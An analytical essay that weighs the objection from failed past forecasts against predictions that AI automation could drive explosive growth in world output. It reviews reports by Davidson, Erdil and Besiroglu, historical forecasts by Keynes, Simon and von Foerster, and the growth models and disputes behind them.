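# Failed past predictions as an objection to forecasts of explosive growth from AI

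## The objection and the growth record behind it

Explosive growth is growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. World output here means gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for inflation. The term belongs to a debate about full automation: the point at which machines can do all, or nearly all, the tasks that people are paid to do, at a competitive cost. (Under partial automation, machines do some tasks while people remain necessary for others.)

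Two long reviews are central to the debate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI judged it about as likely as not this century, provided that AI can do most or all of the work in the economy. They also used a stricter definition, under which output must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

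Growth of 30% a year would double the world economy about every two years and eight months. Sceptics compare this with the record of frontier growth, which is the growth of output per person in the richest and most technically advanced economies, usually represented by the United States. On Davidson's figures, US output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression of the 1930s as the only real exception, and by 2016 it was about 14 times its 1870 level. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers all arrived during that period. Clancy and Besiroglu argue over this record in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate from spring 2023. Matt Clancy, an economist, points out that electricity, modern chemistry and the computer would be hard to find on a chart of US growth.

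US growth sped up during the nineteenth century, before the steady stretch began, and has slowed since about 2000. The pattern of steady growth is also weaker in England and Western Europe. But the other qualifications mostly support the sceptics. The number of researchers had to grow exponentially to keep growth at 2%. Growth also depended on some gains that cannot recur. Davidson cites an estimate by Hsieh and colleagues (2013) that 20% to 40% of growth in US output per person over some sixty years came from better use of talent, as women and black Americans entered jobs previously closed to them. Without those gains, the contribution of new technology looks smaller still.

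The history of computing is a problem for forecasts of explosive growth. The economist Benjamin Jones notes in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a published review of Davidson's report, that the number of calculations a given sum can buy has risen by more than 30% a year. This input to the economy grew explosively for decades, yet US productivity growth, if anything, slowed.

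### Two arguments under one name

Erdil and Besiroglu give the objection a section of its own. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers each changed how people live and work.
2. Growth of output per person in the United States and other developed economies stayed near 2% a year through all of them.
3. These technologies are the right reference class for AI, meaning the set of past cases similar enough to a new case to predict it.
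4. So the probability that AI will cause explosive growth starts out low, before anyone looks at what is particular to AI.
5. Only strong evidence about AI itself can raise it.

People often merge the argument from technologies, which is about what inventions do to growth, with a separate one about how well people predict those effects. This second argument, the argument from forecasts, is that people also predicted booms from earlier technologies, the booms did not come, and so those who now predict one from AI deserve little trust at the outset.

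The tally of technologies and the tally of forecasts need different evidence. An invention from which nobody expected a boom belongs only in the tally of technologies. A forecast can fail because the machine was never built, which counts against the forecaster but isn't evidence of what the machine would have done. This matters because the central claim in both reviews is conditional: if AI can replace human workers across the economy, growth could rise about tenfold. A fair tally of forecasts also has to include predictions that little would change, since some of those were wrong too.

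Both reviews respond to the argument that past technologies did not accelerate growth. Under the heading "Why think AI automation will be different to past automation?", Davidson states the objection that massive automation since 1900, in production and in research, has not changed growth rates. Erdil and Besiroglu's heading is "Previous technological revolutions did not lead to growth acceleration". Neither reply mentions a failed forecast. The critics don't argue from failed forecasts either, since Jones cites farm machinery and computing, and Clancy cites electricity, chemistry and computers. The argument from failed forecasts therefore needs to be checked separately.

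The two replies also differ in how much they concede. Davidson classes the objection as "partially convincing" and agrees that if AI merely continues the old pace of automation, there is no particular reason to expect explosive growth. He disputes step 3 on the grounds that past automation was partial and left bottleneck tasks, essential tasks that limit total output however well the other tasks are done, whereas full automation would leave none. Erdil and Besiroglu accept the argument as far as step 4. They call it sound in general and say that even cheap, working fusion reactors would probably not bring explosive growth. But they claim that AI able to replace workers can meet the demand in step 5, because labour is the one major input that an economy cannot increase by reinvesting its output. They conclude that this objection is "very unlikely" to block explosive growth.

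### How low is low?

The amount of evidence needed to overcome a low starting probability depends on how low that probability is. Erdil and Besiroglu call the chance for a generic technology "quite small" but don't give a number. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from either review.

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it happens on the next trial. If none of *n* past technologies accelerated growth, the starting probability that AI will is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1/6, or about 17%, if the record consists of four technologies (electricity, cars, aircraft and computers), and 1/22, or under 5%, if it consists of twenty.

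The four-technology starting point of 1/6 means odds of 1 to 5. To reach even odds, the evidence about AI has to be five times as likely in a world where AI will cause explosive growth as in a world where it won't. From the twenty-technology starting point of 1/22, the factor is 21. In their debate, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%. Clancy's range includes 1/6, as if he had barely updated on the case for AI being special. Reaching Besiroglu's 65% would take a factor of about 9 from 1/6 and about 39 from 1/22.

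The record doesn't settle whether to count four cases or twenty. Computers run on electricity, and early aircraft flew on the same kind of engine as cars, so these are hardly independent trials. The choice of cases also changes the estimated probability of an acceleration. Adding the dishwasher lowers it, while adding the steam engine, which Erdil and Besiroglu themselves list among the closest precedents for a technology that raises output tenfold, can raise it. If the steam engine counts as one acceleration in five cases, the rule gives 2/7.

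One can also count years instead of inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of Laplace's rule for continuous quantities on a separate problem, estimating a 40% chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth has risen tenfold. Applying the same formula to the years since 1870 gives about a one-in-three chance of an acceleration by 2100, from any cause.

| Cases counted | Starting probability | Factor needed to reach even odds |
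|---|---|---|
| Four technologies, no acceleration | 1/6 (17%) | 5 |
| Twenty technologies, no acceleration | 1/22 (4.5%) | 21 |
| Four technologies plus the steam engine, one acceleration | 2/7 (29%) | 2.5 |
| Years from 1870 to 2026, no acceleration; chance by 2100 | about 32% | about 2 |

With no cases to go on, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2, but nobody thinks that half of all inventions speed up the world economy. Even the lower figures in the table are therefore probably too high for a generic technology. The record supports a low probability, but not any particular number. The number matters because modest evidence can meet an objection based on a factor of 2, while meeting one based on a factor of 21 needs a very good theory.

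### The longer record

All of this takes for granted that the right cases come from after 1870. Davidson's main counter is to look further back. On the estimates he uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% took more than six thousand years, and the rise from 0.3% to 3% about five hundred. A forecaster who always assumed that growth would stay within its observed range would have been badly wrong both times. (No one in 5000 BCE was making such forecasts, of course. This is a failure of a method, not of any actual forecaster.)

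The opposite method has also failed, and more recently. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague, fitted a model of ever-accelerating growth to the long-run record, and its median date for explosive growth is 2043. The model put growth in 2020 at about 7%, when the actual trend was around 3%. When fitted to French output per person, it overshoots every observation after 1870. Davidson's explanation may well be right, but it was added after the miss. He argues that birth rates began to fall as incomes rose, so extra output stopped producing extra people.

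Davidson acknowledges that the ancient figures are also unreliable. He thinks the true data might show roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1600, followed by one slow step up, a view he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. His own dates are inconsistent, since he has growth passing 0.3% in 1400 but elsewhere writes that by 1750 it had never been higher than 0.3%. The old data matter more for some uses than for others. In Roodman's model, starting the series in 1300 instead of 10,000 BCE moves the median date for explosive growth from 2043 to 2098, and starting it in 1800 moves the date to 2213, though Davidson warns that the model fits these shorter series badly.

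Jones accepts that growth accelerated enormously, and supports this with an argument that doesn't rely on ancient statistics. US income per person is now about 100 times the level below which people starve. If it had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been at starvation level about 230 years ago, around the end of the eighteenth century, so growth before then must have been far slower.

Jones objects to measuring the past acceleration as a ratio, because the result depends on how low early growth was. A rise to 3% is tenfold if early growth was 0.3%, a hundredfold if it was 0.03%, and infinite if it was zero, in which case the same logic would make infinite growth consistent with history. Jones treats as solid only the fact that growth once rose by about three percentage points, and nothing in the record resembles a rise of thirty points.

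Davidson concedes that this makes him rely less on the argument, but he does not drop it. He imagines two economists in 1600. One says that growth has risen tenfold before and might again. The other answers, as Jones does, that the ratio is unreliable and that people have only seen growth rise by 0.3 percentage points. The first economist turns out to be right. To keep the ratio from growing without limit, Davidson also proposes using only an early growth rate that lasted through several doublings of world output. This rule is sensible, but at 0.03% a year one doubling takes about 2,300 years, so applying it means trusting the data where they are worst.

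Jones seems to have the stronger argument about the number, since history has not shown that a tenfold rise can be repeated. But Davidson's weaker point still holds, because being outside the observed range is a poor reason to dismiss a growth rate out of hand.

The two reference classes are consistent with each other. Most inventions don't change the growth rate, but it has risen a great deal because of a few exceptional changes, above all farming and industrialisation. So any given technology can have a low starting probability of speeding up growth, even if there is a fair chance that something eventually will again. The dispute is over whether AI is an ordinary invention or one of the exceptions.

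The forecast of explosive growth sounds a lot like "this time is different", and Davidson partly accepts that description, since he claims that AI research will eventually yield far higher returns than the average research of the past century. But he also argues that AI could restore an older pattern of growth. For most of history, he says, labour was an accumulable input, meaning that its quantity rose when more output was invested in it, because more food meant more people. AI that can substitute for workers would make this true again, so "this time will be the same" as before about 1880. This defence applies only if AI really does substitute for workers across a very wide range of tasks, in research as well as production. By Davidson's own account, AI that continues automating at the old pace belongs in the same category as electricity and the computer.

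## What earlier forecasters predicted and what happened

Some forecasters wrongly predicted something like a boom from earlier technology, as the objection from failed predictions assumes. But the famous forecasts predicted much less growth than their reputation suggests, and one of the best known was about right on growth.

In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, which implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. At the 2% trend, US output per person multiplies about 6.7 times between 1930 and 2026, which is within his range with four years left. Keynes also made a broader claim that humanity would soon solve the problem of scarcity, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition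 was met, but the income forecast has still held up. He also predicted a fifteen-hour working week, but a full-time job in a rich country still takes more than twice that.

### Forecasts based on machines

In a 1957 lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He predicted that in the "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) puts the horizon for the changes predicted in the lecture at about ten years. One of them, a computer becoming world chess champion, took forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No such machines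 existed by 1985, though RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests that he may have been wrong only about the timing.

According to a review of old AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016), early forecasters may have been optimistic partly because some researchers expected to find out fairly easily how the human mind works, which would have let them copy it.

Simon's book *The Shape of Automation* also projected that the average family would earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. The economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at this projection in a March 1966 review, writing that Simon assumed 3% growth a year (quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety*, 2013). Simon answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books, giving averages of $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006. Doubling in twenty years takes 3.5% growth a year,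 so either Heilbroner or Simon was rounding.

Those figures imply a family income of about $7,000 in 1966. Had it then grown at the 2% trend of output per person, it would have reached about $15,500 by 2006, so Simon's figure was roughly 80% too high. This is a rough check, because family income and output per person can diverge. The error amounts to only a percentage point or two of growth a year. Although Simon expected machines to be able to do any human job by 1985, he expected incomes to double only every twenty years.

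A 1960 essay by Simon helps explain how he could hold both views. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses his picture of the workplace of 1985, in which people keep a comparative advantage in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and getting around on rough ground. Comparative advantage means that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, so people can keep a job that a machine could also do. A machine can be capable of a task and still cost too much to use. If Simon also had this in mind in 1965, he never predicted full automation, which requires machines to compete on cost.

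The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) came closest to forecasting a boom, in a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. It wrote that computers joined to self-regulating machines produce "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity" that needs less and less human labour, and it treated this as a new era that had already begun. The committee gave no growth rate that could be checked, but output that was nearly unlimited in any useful sense would have shown up in the statistics, and growth in output per person stayed near 2%. The expected job losses had not appeared two years later either, when Simon pointed out in his letter that US unemployment was below 4% and falling.

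The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) describes a 1960s debate in which people saw automation as "a problem of abundance". Most people at the time were not arguing about growth. Heilbroner worried that families would run out of things to buy, and Simon replied that people could think of reasonable ways to spend $112,000 a year.

Similar language has returned since. Zócalo Public Square's *How ‘Automation’ Made America Work Harder* criticises the consultancy McKinsey for placing the world "on the cusp of a new automation age", and points out that US labour productivity grew about 60% more slowly in 2005–2018 than in 1998–2004. This criticism seems a little unfair, because McKinsey's phrase is about the years to come, and slow growth beforehand doesn't refute it.

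### Extrapolations of accelerating growth

Other forecasters started from a curve and left machines out of it. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* whose title gave the date on which world population would become infinite: Friday, 13 November 2026. Animals in a confined space grow more slowly as they crowd each other. People communicate and cooperate, the paper's argument went, so a larger human population might grow faster. The resulting formula is

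N = K / (T − t)^k

where N is population, t is the year, T is doomsday and K is a constant. Fitting it to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ gave a T in late 2026 and a k of 0.99. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate in any year is about 1 divided by the number of years left. That comes to 1.5% in 1960 and 10% a decade before the end, and it passes 30% in 2023.

The formula's projections were relatively accurate until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, cited in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The formula gives 5.5 billion people for 1993, close to the true figure of about 5.6 billion. But it gives 10.9 billion for 2010, when there were about 7 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. For 1968, it implies annual growth of 1.7%. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman,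 2020) reports that population growth peaked that year at 2.1%, so a forecaster checking the formula then would have concluded that it was too conservative.

The exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs. The paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the window is open until 2032, but the prediction can no longer come true. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The prediction was also conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years, and von Foerster and his co-authors proposed preventing this by bringing the average family down to slightly more than two children. Birth rates fell across most of the world, and the condition was not met.

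Sibani and Rasmussen (2020), in *Human wealth evolution*, applied a similar idea to income. In their model, people collaborate more intensively as they grow richer. They fitted it to eight centuries of output per person in Britain, France and Sweden, and the fitted curve reaches a singularity, the point where output becomes infinite, near 2020 in all three countries. Output per person did not surge in the years before 2020, and that year it fell in all three countries because of the pandemic.

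Roodman's model of accelerating growth is more careful than either because it allows for chance. Roodman fitted it to the long-run record and then simulated thousands of alternative histories. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527 when the simulations start from 10,000 BCE, and 2047, give or take 16 years, when they start from the actual output of 2019. He doesn't take the infinity literally, but concludes that a system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable and could explode or collapse.

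The pandemic made 2020 a poor year for testing the model's 7% forecast, but the gap between the model and the trend already existed. Davidson's post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains the cause. The model calculates the growth rate from the size of the economy, with the rate doubling each time output rises about 3.5-fold, and does not directly use recent growth rates.

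To check the model against recent data, Davidson uses a test of Roodman's that fits the model to the data before a given date, simulates the next step many times, and finds where the real figure ranks among the simulated ones. World output in 1980 was between the 40th and 50th percentiles, but the figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 were all between the 20th and 30th. Davidson calls these results surprising but not hugely so. That is reasonable for each one alone, but four in a row are harder to dismiss. If the model were correct, the results would be independent of each other, and the chance of four consecutive results below the 30th percentile would be under 1%. This pattern should be discounted somewhat because it was picked out after seeing the data. But the model also underpredicted output in 1820, 1870 and 1913, when the real figure was above the 90th percentile each time.

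Davidson adds a comparison with earlier pauses. The world economy grew 5.4-fold between 1970 and 2020 without growth speeding up. In the slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE it grew only 1.7-fold, and between 1200 and 1400 it did not grow at all. The recent pause is short in years but the longest of the three when measured by how much the economy grew, which weakly suggests a lasting cause. (The main candidate is the fall in birth rates.)

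To correct the starting point, Davidson built a version of the model that starts from today's growth rate of about 3% and makes growth in each period depend on growth in the period before. This moves the median date for explosive growth from 2043 to 2082. The delay is long because the first doublings of the growth rate take the most time in this kind of model. Growth must double 1.8 times to rise from 2% to 7%, and another 1.8 times to reach 24%. In Roodman's version, the first and slower of these increases has already happened.

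The adjusted date depends heavily on modeling choices. Giving less weight to ancient data moves it to about 2090. In his post, Davidson also tried a starting growth rate of 2%, which pushed the date to 2110 or later, but 2% is the growth rate of output per person in frontier economies and is too low for the whole world economy. The range matters more than the median. Davidson's 80% interval runs from 2035 to 2870, while Roodman's ran from 2034 to 2065. An interval of more than eight centuries is very hard to prove wrong and is not much use for predicting growth this century.

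*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still finds a median year of 2047. Roodman contrasts this with the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, and argues from the contrast that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

### How many predicted explosive growth

| Forecast | Growth predicted | Outcome |
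|---|---|---|
| Keynes on incomes, 1930 | 1.4–2.1% a year per person | About 2% |
| Simon and Newell on machines, 1957 | No rate | Machines decades late |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | Population growth above 30% a year from 2023 | Below 1% |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964 | "Almost unlimited" capacity, no rate | About 2% per person |
| Simon on machines, 1965 | No rate | Not achieved by 1985 |
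| Simon on incomes, 1966 | About 3.5% a year per family | About 2% (output per person) |
| Sibani and Rasmussen, 2020 | Infinite income near 2020 | No surge |
| Roodman, 2020 | 7% in 2020, 30% by 2043 | Trend of about 3%; 2043 still to come |

Three of the eight forecasts imply growth of 30% or more, and all three extrapolate a curve rather than rely on a particular invention. Of the forecasts based on machines, only Simon's gives a growth rate, 3.5%. The objection usually combines failed forecasts of thinking machines with failed forecasts of infinite growth, but none of the eight was a forecast that computers would make the economy grow ten times as fast.

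The failure of the Triple Revolution committee's forecast tells us more about growth than the failure of Simon's forecasts about machines. The machines Simon predicted did not arrive, so we can't learn from his forecasts how they would have affected growth. Computers and automatic controls did spread through industry, but the abundance the committee promised did not follow. Only a failure like the committee's can be evidence against the claim that full automation would bring explosive growth, and this one is weak evidence because the automation was only partial.

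Simon's record is relevant to whether full automation will happen at all, and so to any forecast that doesn't assume it, such as Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100. If, for illustration, AI has an 80% chance of automating the vast majority of tasks this century, and explosive growth would then have Besiroglu's 65% chance, the chance of both is 52%. Halving the 80% because AI researchers have been too hopeful before lowers the result to 26%, while the 65% stays the same. Forecasters in 2026 can test systems that Simon could only imagine, so this discount should shrink as the machines improve.

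The extrapolations are the more useful warning for the conditional claim. Von Foerster's formula fitted two thousand years of data with a typical error of 7% and worked for three more decades, until conditions moved outside the range it was based on. Erdil and Besiroglu give a similar caution about their own estimate of even odds of explosive growth, which depends on applying economic models outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

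### Forecasts that were too low

Pessimistic forecasts have also failed. In December 1938 the economist Alvin Hansen told the American Economic Association that high unemployment might persist in the United States because slower population growth and the end of territorial expansion had left too few investment opportunities. A baby boom and a long period of strong growth followed.

Skeptics of AI have also been wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", according to RealClearBooks. He was describing the programs of the day, but he used the remark to argue that AI had reached its limits. Two years later, a program at MIT beat him at chess.

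A more recent and better measured case is from 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022 and about 50% by 2025. The best system reached 50% in 2022.

In the article that praised Simon's 1960 essay, Langlois made a mistake that took longer to show. He argued that, whatever the limits of AI, it would still make economic sense to build narrow machines for well-defined tasks, while people moved into work that calls for judgement. But the leading AI products of 2026 are general-purpose models that handle programming, translation and legal drafting.

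Forecasts of AI capabilities in the 1950s and 1960s were far too early, and some recent ones were too late. These errors are a reason to widen the range of dates for full automation, but a poor reason to move all the dates later. Faster progress than expected on AI tests makes full automation more likely to arrive soon, but leaves open whether explosive growth would follow.

### Which forecasts people remember

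The forecasts above are ones that people remembered, and people don't remember forecasts at random. Half a century later, popular articles still quote Simon's line about machines doing any work a man can do. His 1960 essay, which left a role for human workers, is obscure even among his own writings, although Langlois judged that it had held up "remarkably well". MacEachern told Gibbs that the fixed date and the talk of a population "squeeze" made von Foerster's paper unforgettable, since most readers would get lost in its mathematics. Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week is far better known than his forecast of the growth rate.

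Estimating the failure rate fairly would require a list of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out. Such a list would surely include many unremarkable successes, so forecasters as a group would look better than they do now. That would not obviously help the case for explosive growth, though, because most of those successes would be forecasts that growth would continue at about 2% a year, which is what sceptics predict now.

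## Why growth models treat full automation differently

Davidson uses the example of making a cheese sandwich to explain why growth stayed steady through a century of automation. The work has three steps: making the bread, making the cheese and putting them together. If machines do the first two steps far faster than people did, sandwiches still get made only as fast as a person can assemble them.

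Farming followed this pattern. Agriculture was once a very large part of the economy, so overall growth depended heavily on how fast farms improved. Machines then made food plentiful, people in rich countries valued extra food less, and its price fell. Agriculture is now such a small share of output that even a big improvement in farming barely raises the total. If people's demand for food had been unlimited, farming would have kept more of its share, and its progress would have added more to overall growth.

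Full automation would leave no step for a person to hold up. Davidson draws on a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which every task is essential, so growth depends on whatever is hardest to improve. (Benjamin Jones is the same economist who reviewed Davidson's report and disagreed with it.)

### Workers that output can buy

The sandwich example explains why growth did not speed up. Davidson uses a feedback loop to explain why it might. Before about 1880, extra output supported more people, whose ideas raised output again. The demographic transition, a fall in birth rates, broke this loop. Ordinary machines could not restore it because they need people to use them. Factories that keep making laptops, for example, eventually make more than people can use.

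Davidson imagines Google announcing robots that can do any human job for less money. Output would then be reinvested in more robots, which would do research as well as factory work, and their ideas would raise output again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar case about physical industry, where the stock of machines has not grown explosively but might if AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour.

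Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition for accelerating growth exactly. They write output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, and K is the stock of accumulable inputs. The exponent β measures the returns to those inputs. If it is 1, doubling them doubles output. Research raises A, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises A by r%, growth accelerates when

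r + β > 1

Reinvesting an extra 1% of output adds about 1% to research effort and 1% to the other inputs. The extra research then raises output by roughly r%, and the other extra inputs raise it by roughly β%. If these gains total more than 1%, each round of reinvestment adds more to output than the one before.

Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 for r, an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) that already allows for ideas getting harder to find. So β has to be above 0.68 for r + β to exceed 1. If AI can do all the work, β should be close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and its workforce would double output. That would make r + β about 1.32.

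Without such AI, the sum is much lower. In another part of the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of 0.7 and capital 0.3. Investment can't produce more people, so of the two only capital's 0.3 counts towards the sum, which is 0.62. This is why they can concede the point about fusion. Money can already buy more energy, and cheap reactors would raise output but, like electricity and computers before them, wouldn't allow investment to produce more labour.

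They rate this objection "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, which the scale in their appendix defines as a probability of 1–10%. The figure is so low partly because they count bottlenecks, regulation and slow automation as separate objections, each rated "unlikely" (10–33%), and argue that the record of past technologies adds nothing if those fail. But that record is much of the evidence that bottlenecks matter, so a reader who finds it persuasive could reasonably raise the probabilities for those objections instead.

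Growth could also reach 30% without technological progress. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold TFP fixed and let the economy invest in AI workers. Growth passes 30% if an AI that does one person's work costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output that the economy saves. Using 2023 hardware prices and a middling estimate of the human brain's computation, they put the cost at $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. If the brain does ten times as much computation as that estimate, the economy would have to save everything it produces. But hardware prices were halving every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about eight years.

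### What partial automation would do

Both of those models assume AI that can replace workers everywhere. For AI that leaves some tasks to people, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output rises by a factor of

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

where f is the share of tasks left to people and ρ (rho) measures how easily one task can replace another. When ρ is below zero, every task is essential, and the further below zero it is, the worse the bottlenecks.

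With ρ = −1, the factor is 1/f². If machines take over half the tasks and do them in almost unlimited quantity, output doubles even if the workers on the other tasks carry on as before. The displaced workers then move to those remaining tasks, which doubles the number of people doing them, and output doubles again.

| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplies by | Growth if spread over a century | Growth if spread over a decade |
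|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 1.4% a year | 15% a year |
| 75% | 16 | 2.8% a year | 32% a year |
| 90% | 100 | 4.7% a year | 58% a year |

How fast automation happens affects growth as much as how far it goes. Automating half the tasks over a century would be hard to spot on a chart of US growth, while automating three-quarters of them in a decade would cause explosive growth.

The weak point is the assumption that automated tasks receive nearly unlimited input. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI adds only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation raises output no more than tenfold. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, far fewer than the human workforce. The result also depends on ρ, since with 90% of tasks automated, output rises about 32-fold if ρ is −2 and about 3,200-fold if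 it is −0.4. Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for ρ from studies of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which is not quite the same as how easily one task replaces another.

Jones is much less optimistic about the same case. He told Davidson that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson replied that the standard ρ of −½ implies a fourfold rise. Davidson's figure matches the one in the table only by coincidence, because it leaves out the gain from moving displaced workers, which would make the rise eightfold at the same ρ. Jones didn't state his ρ, but a 50% rise implies about −1.7 if nobody changes jobs. If people do move, the formula always gives at least a doubling, so Jones's figure looks too low for anything but the short run.

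### Clancy's rejoinder

Clancy acknowledges in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?*, his introduction to the debate with Besiroglu, that the claim of explosive growth follows from "pretty mainstream models". He objects that the same reasoning should have applied to earlier automation. Machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and the people who did calculations by hand. Firms could build as many of these machines as they wanted, and the displaced workers moved to other jobs, yet growth stayed steady. The incentive to automate has also been rising for a century, along with wages and the size of the market. Research spending rose in response, but growth still did not pick up. This suggests to Clancy that Besiroglu's model is "missing something important".

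The first half of this criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because the formula already assumes unlimited machines on automated tasks and still gives modest growth when automation spreads slowly. If machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year and ρ = −1, output grows by about 2% a year indefinitely. Clancy describes a similar balance, in which automation frees 1% of the workforce each year while innovation gets 1% harder.

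But if machines take over 1% of the *original* tasks each year, growth starts at 2%, reaches 4% when half the tasks are left, and passes 30% when about 8% are left. Erdil and Besiroglu expect something like this late surge, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones that constrain everything else. The past century looks much more like the first pattern. This supports Clancy, since explosive growth would require a break from that pattern. Besiroglu agrees that explosive growth most likely requires accelerating or full automation.

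Besiroglu expects the break because of how AI automates. Engineers had to design each past machine, which took over a small piece of production and often required expensive changes to everything around it. A general AI system could take on many tasks at once with fewer changes, and developers can improve it by buying more computing power. He estimated that the computation used to train AI systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade, a 100-million-fold increase. (Doubling every six months for ten years gives only about a million-fold increase.) On these trends, he expected computing power to grow from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within a few decades.

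Clancy pointed out that the extra computing had not yet raised economic growth. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", among them scarce materials, licensing rules, missing training data and customers who want to deal with a person. Together they could keep automation slow, even though no single one would be enough to do so.

Besiroglu's 65% and Clancy's 10–20% are their probabilities for growth of about 20% a year, ten times the past century's average, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu explains well why earlier machines didn't accelerate growth. His answer on incentives is weaker because it depends on AI spreading through the economy much faster than those machines did, which growth theory can't establish.

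### Limits that automation would not remove

Jones doubts that even full automation would remove the bottlenecks. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone across town faster and may slow traffic. Faster travel requires a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one takes experiments. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to choose between its theories, it would have to wait for someone to build it.

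This is a serious problem for the sandwich argument, because waiting for an experiment is not a task that anyone is paid to do, so the wait could remain even after every job is automated. Besiroglu replies that researchers could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, design better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. That seems right for rockets but less convincing for a drug whose effects take ten years to appear, unless simulations become good enough to replace the trial.

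The condition for accelerating growth would still hold if such limits lowered β from 1 to 0.68. How much they would lower β is unknown.

Davidson also argues that output could rise a lot before bottlenecks limited it. World output per person is around $10,000 a year, and some people consume more than $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take about 18 years at 30% growth. Davidson thinks it would require little new infrastructure. Jones objects that much of this growth would come from poor countries catching up, and that they lag because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights. But Jones finds a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a longer period of it, and a decade would still count as explosive growth.

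Samuel Hammond criticizes the models more directly in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He calls their forecasts "a trivial consequence of these knife-edge dynamics", meaning that a tiny change in one exponent decides whether growth fades or accelerates to infinity. This is unfair to Erdil and Besiroglu, whose condition holds for any β above 0.68. As Davidson points out, steady growth usually requires an exact balance, so the criticism applies at least as well to many models that predict steady growth.

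Hammond's doubts about research are harder to dismiss. He expects the 0.32 return to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If it reached zero while β was 1, growth could still be fast but would stop accelerating, and any input in short supply would then slow it down. He also questions whether gains in one industry carry over to the next. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in making pizza more cheaply, but people eventually get sick of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help make hamburgers. Consumers also have only 24 hours in a day. Hammond still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%.

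### How far to trust the models

Clancy worries about relying on models so far outside the conditions they were built for. Every model leaves things out, and an omission that is harmless in normal times may be decisive in an economy unlike any before.

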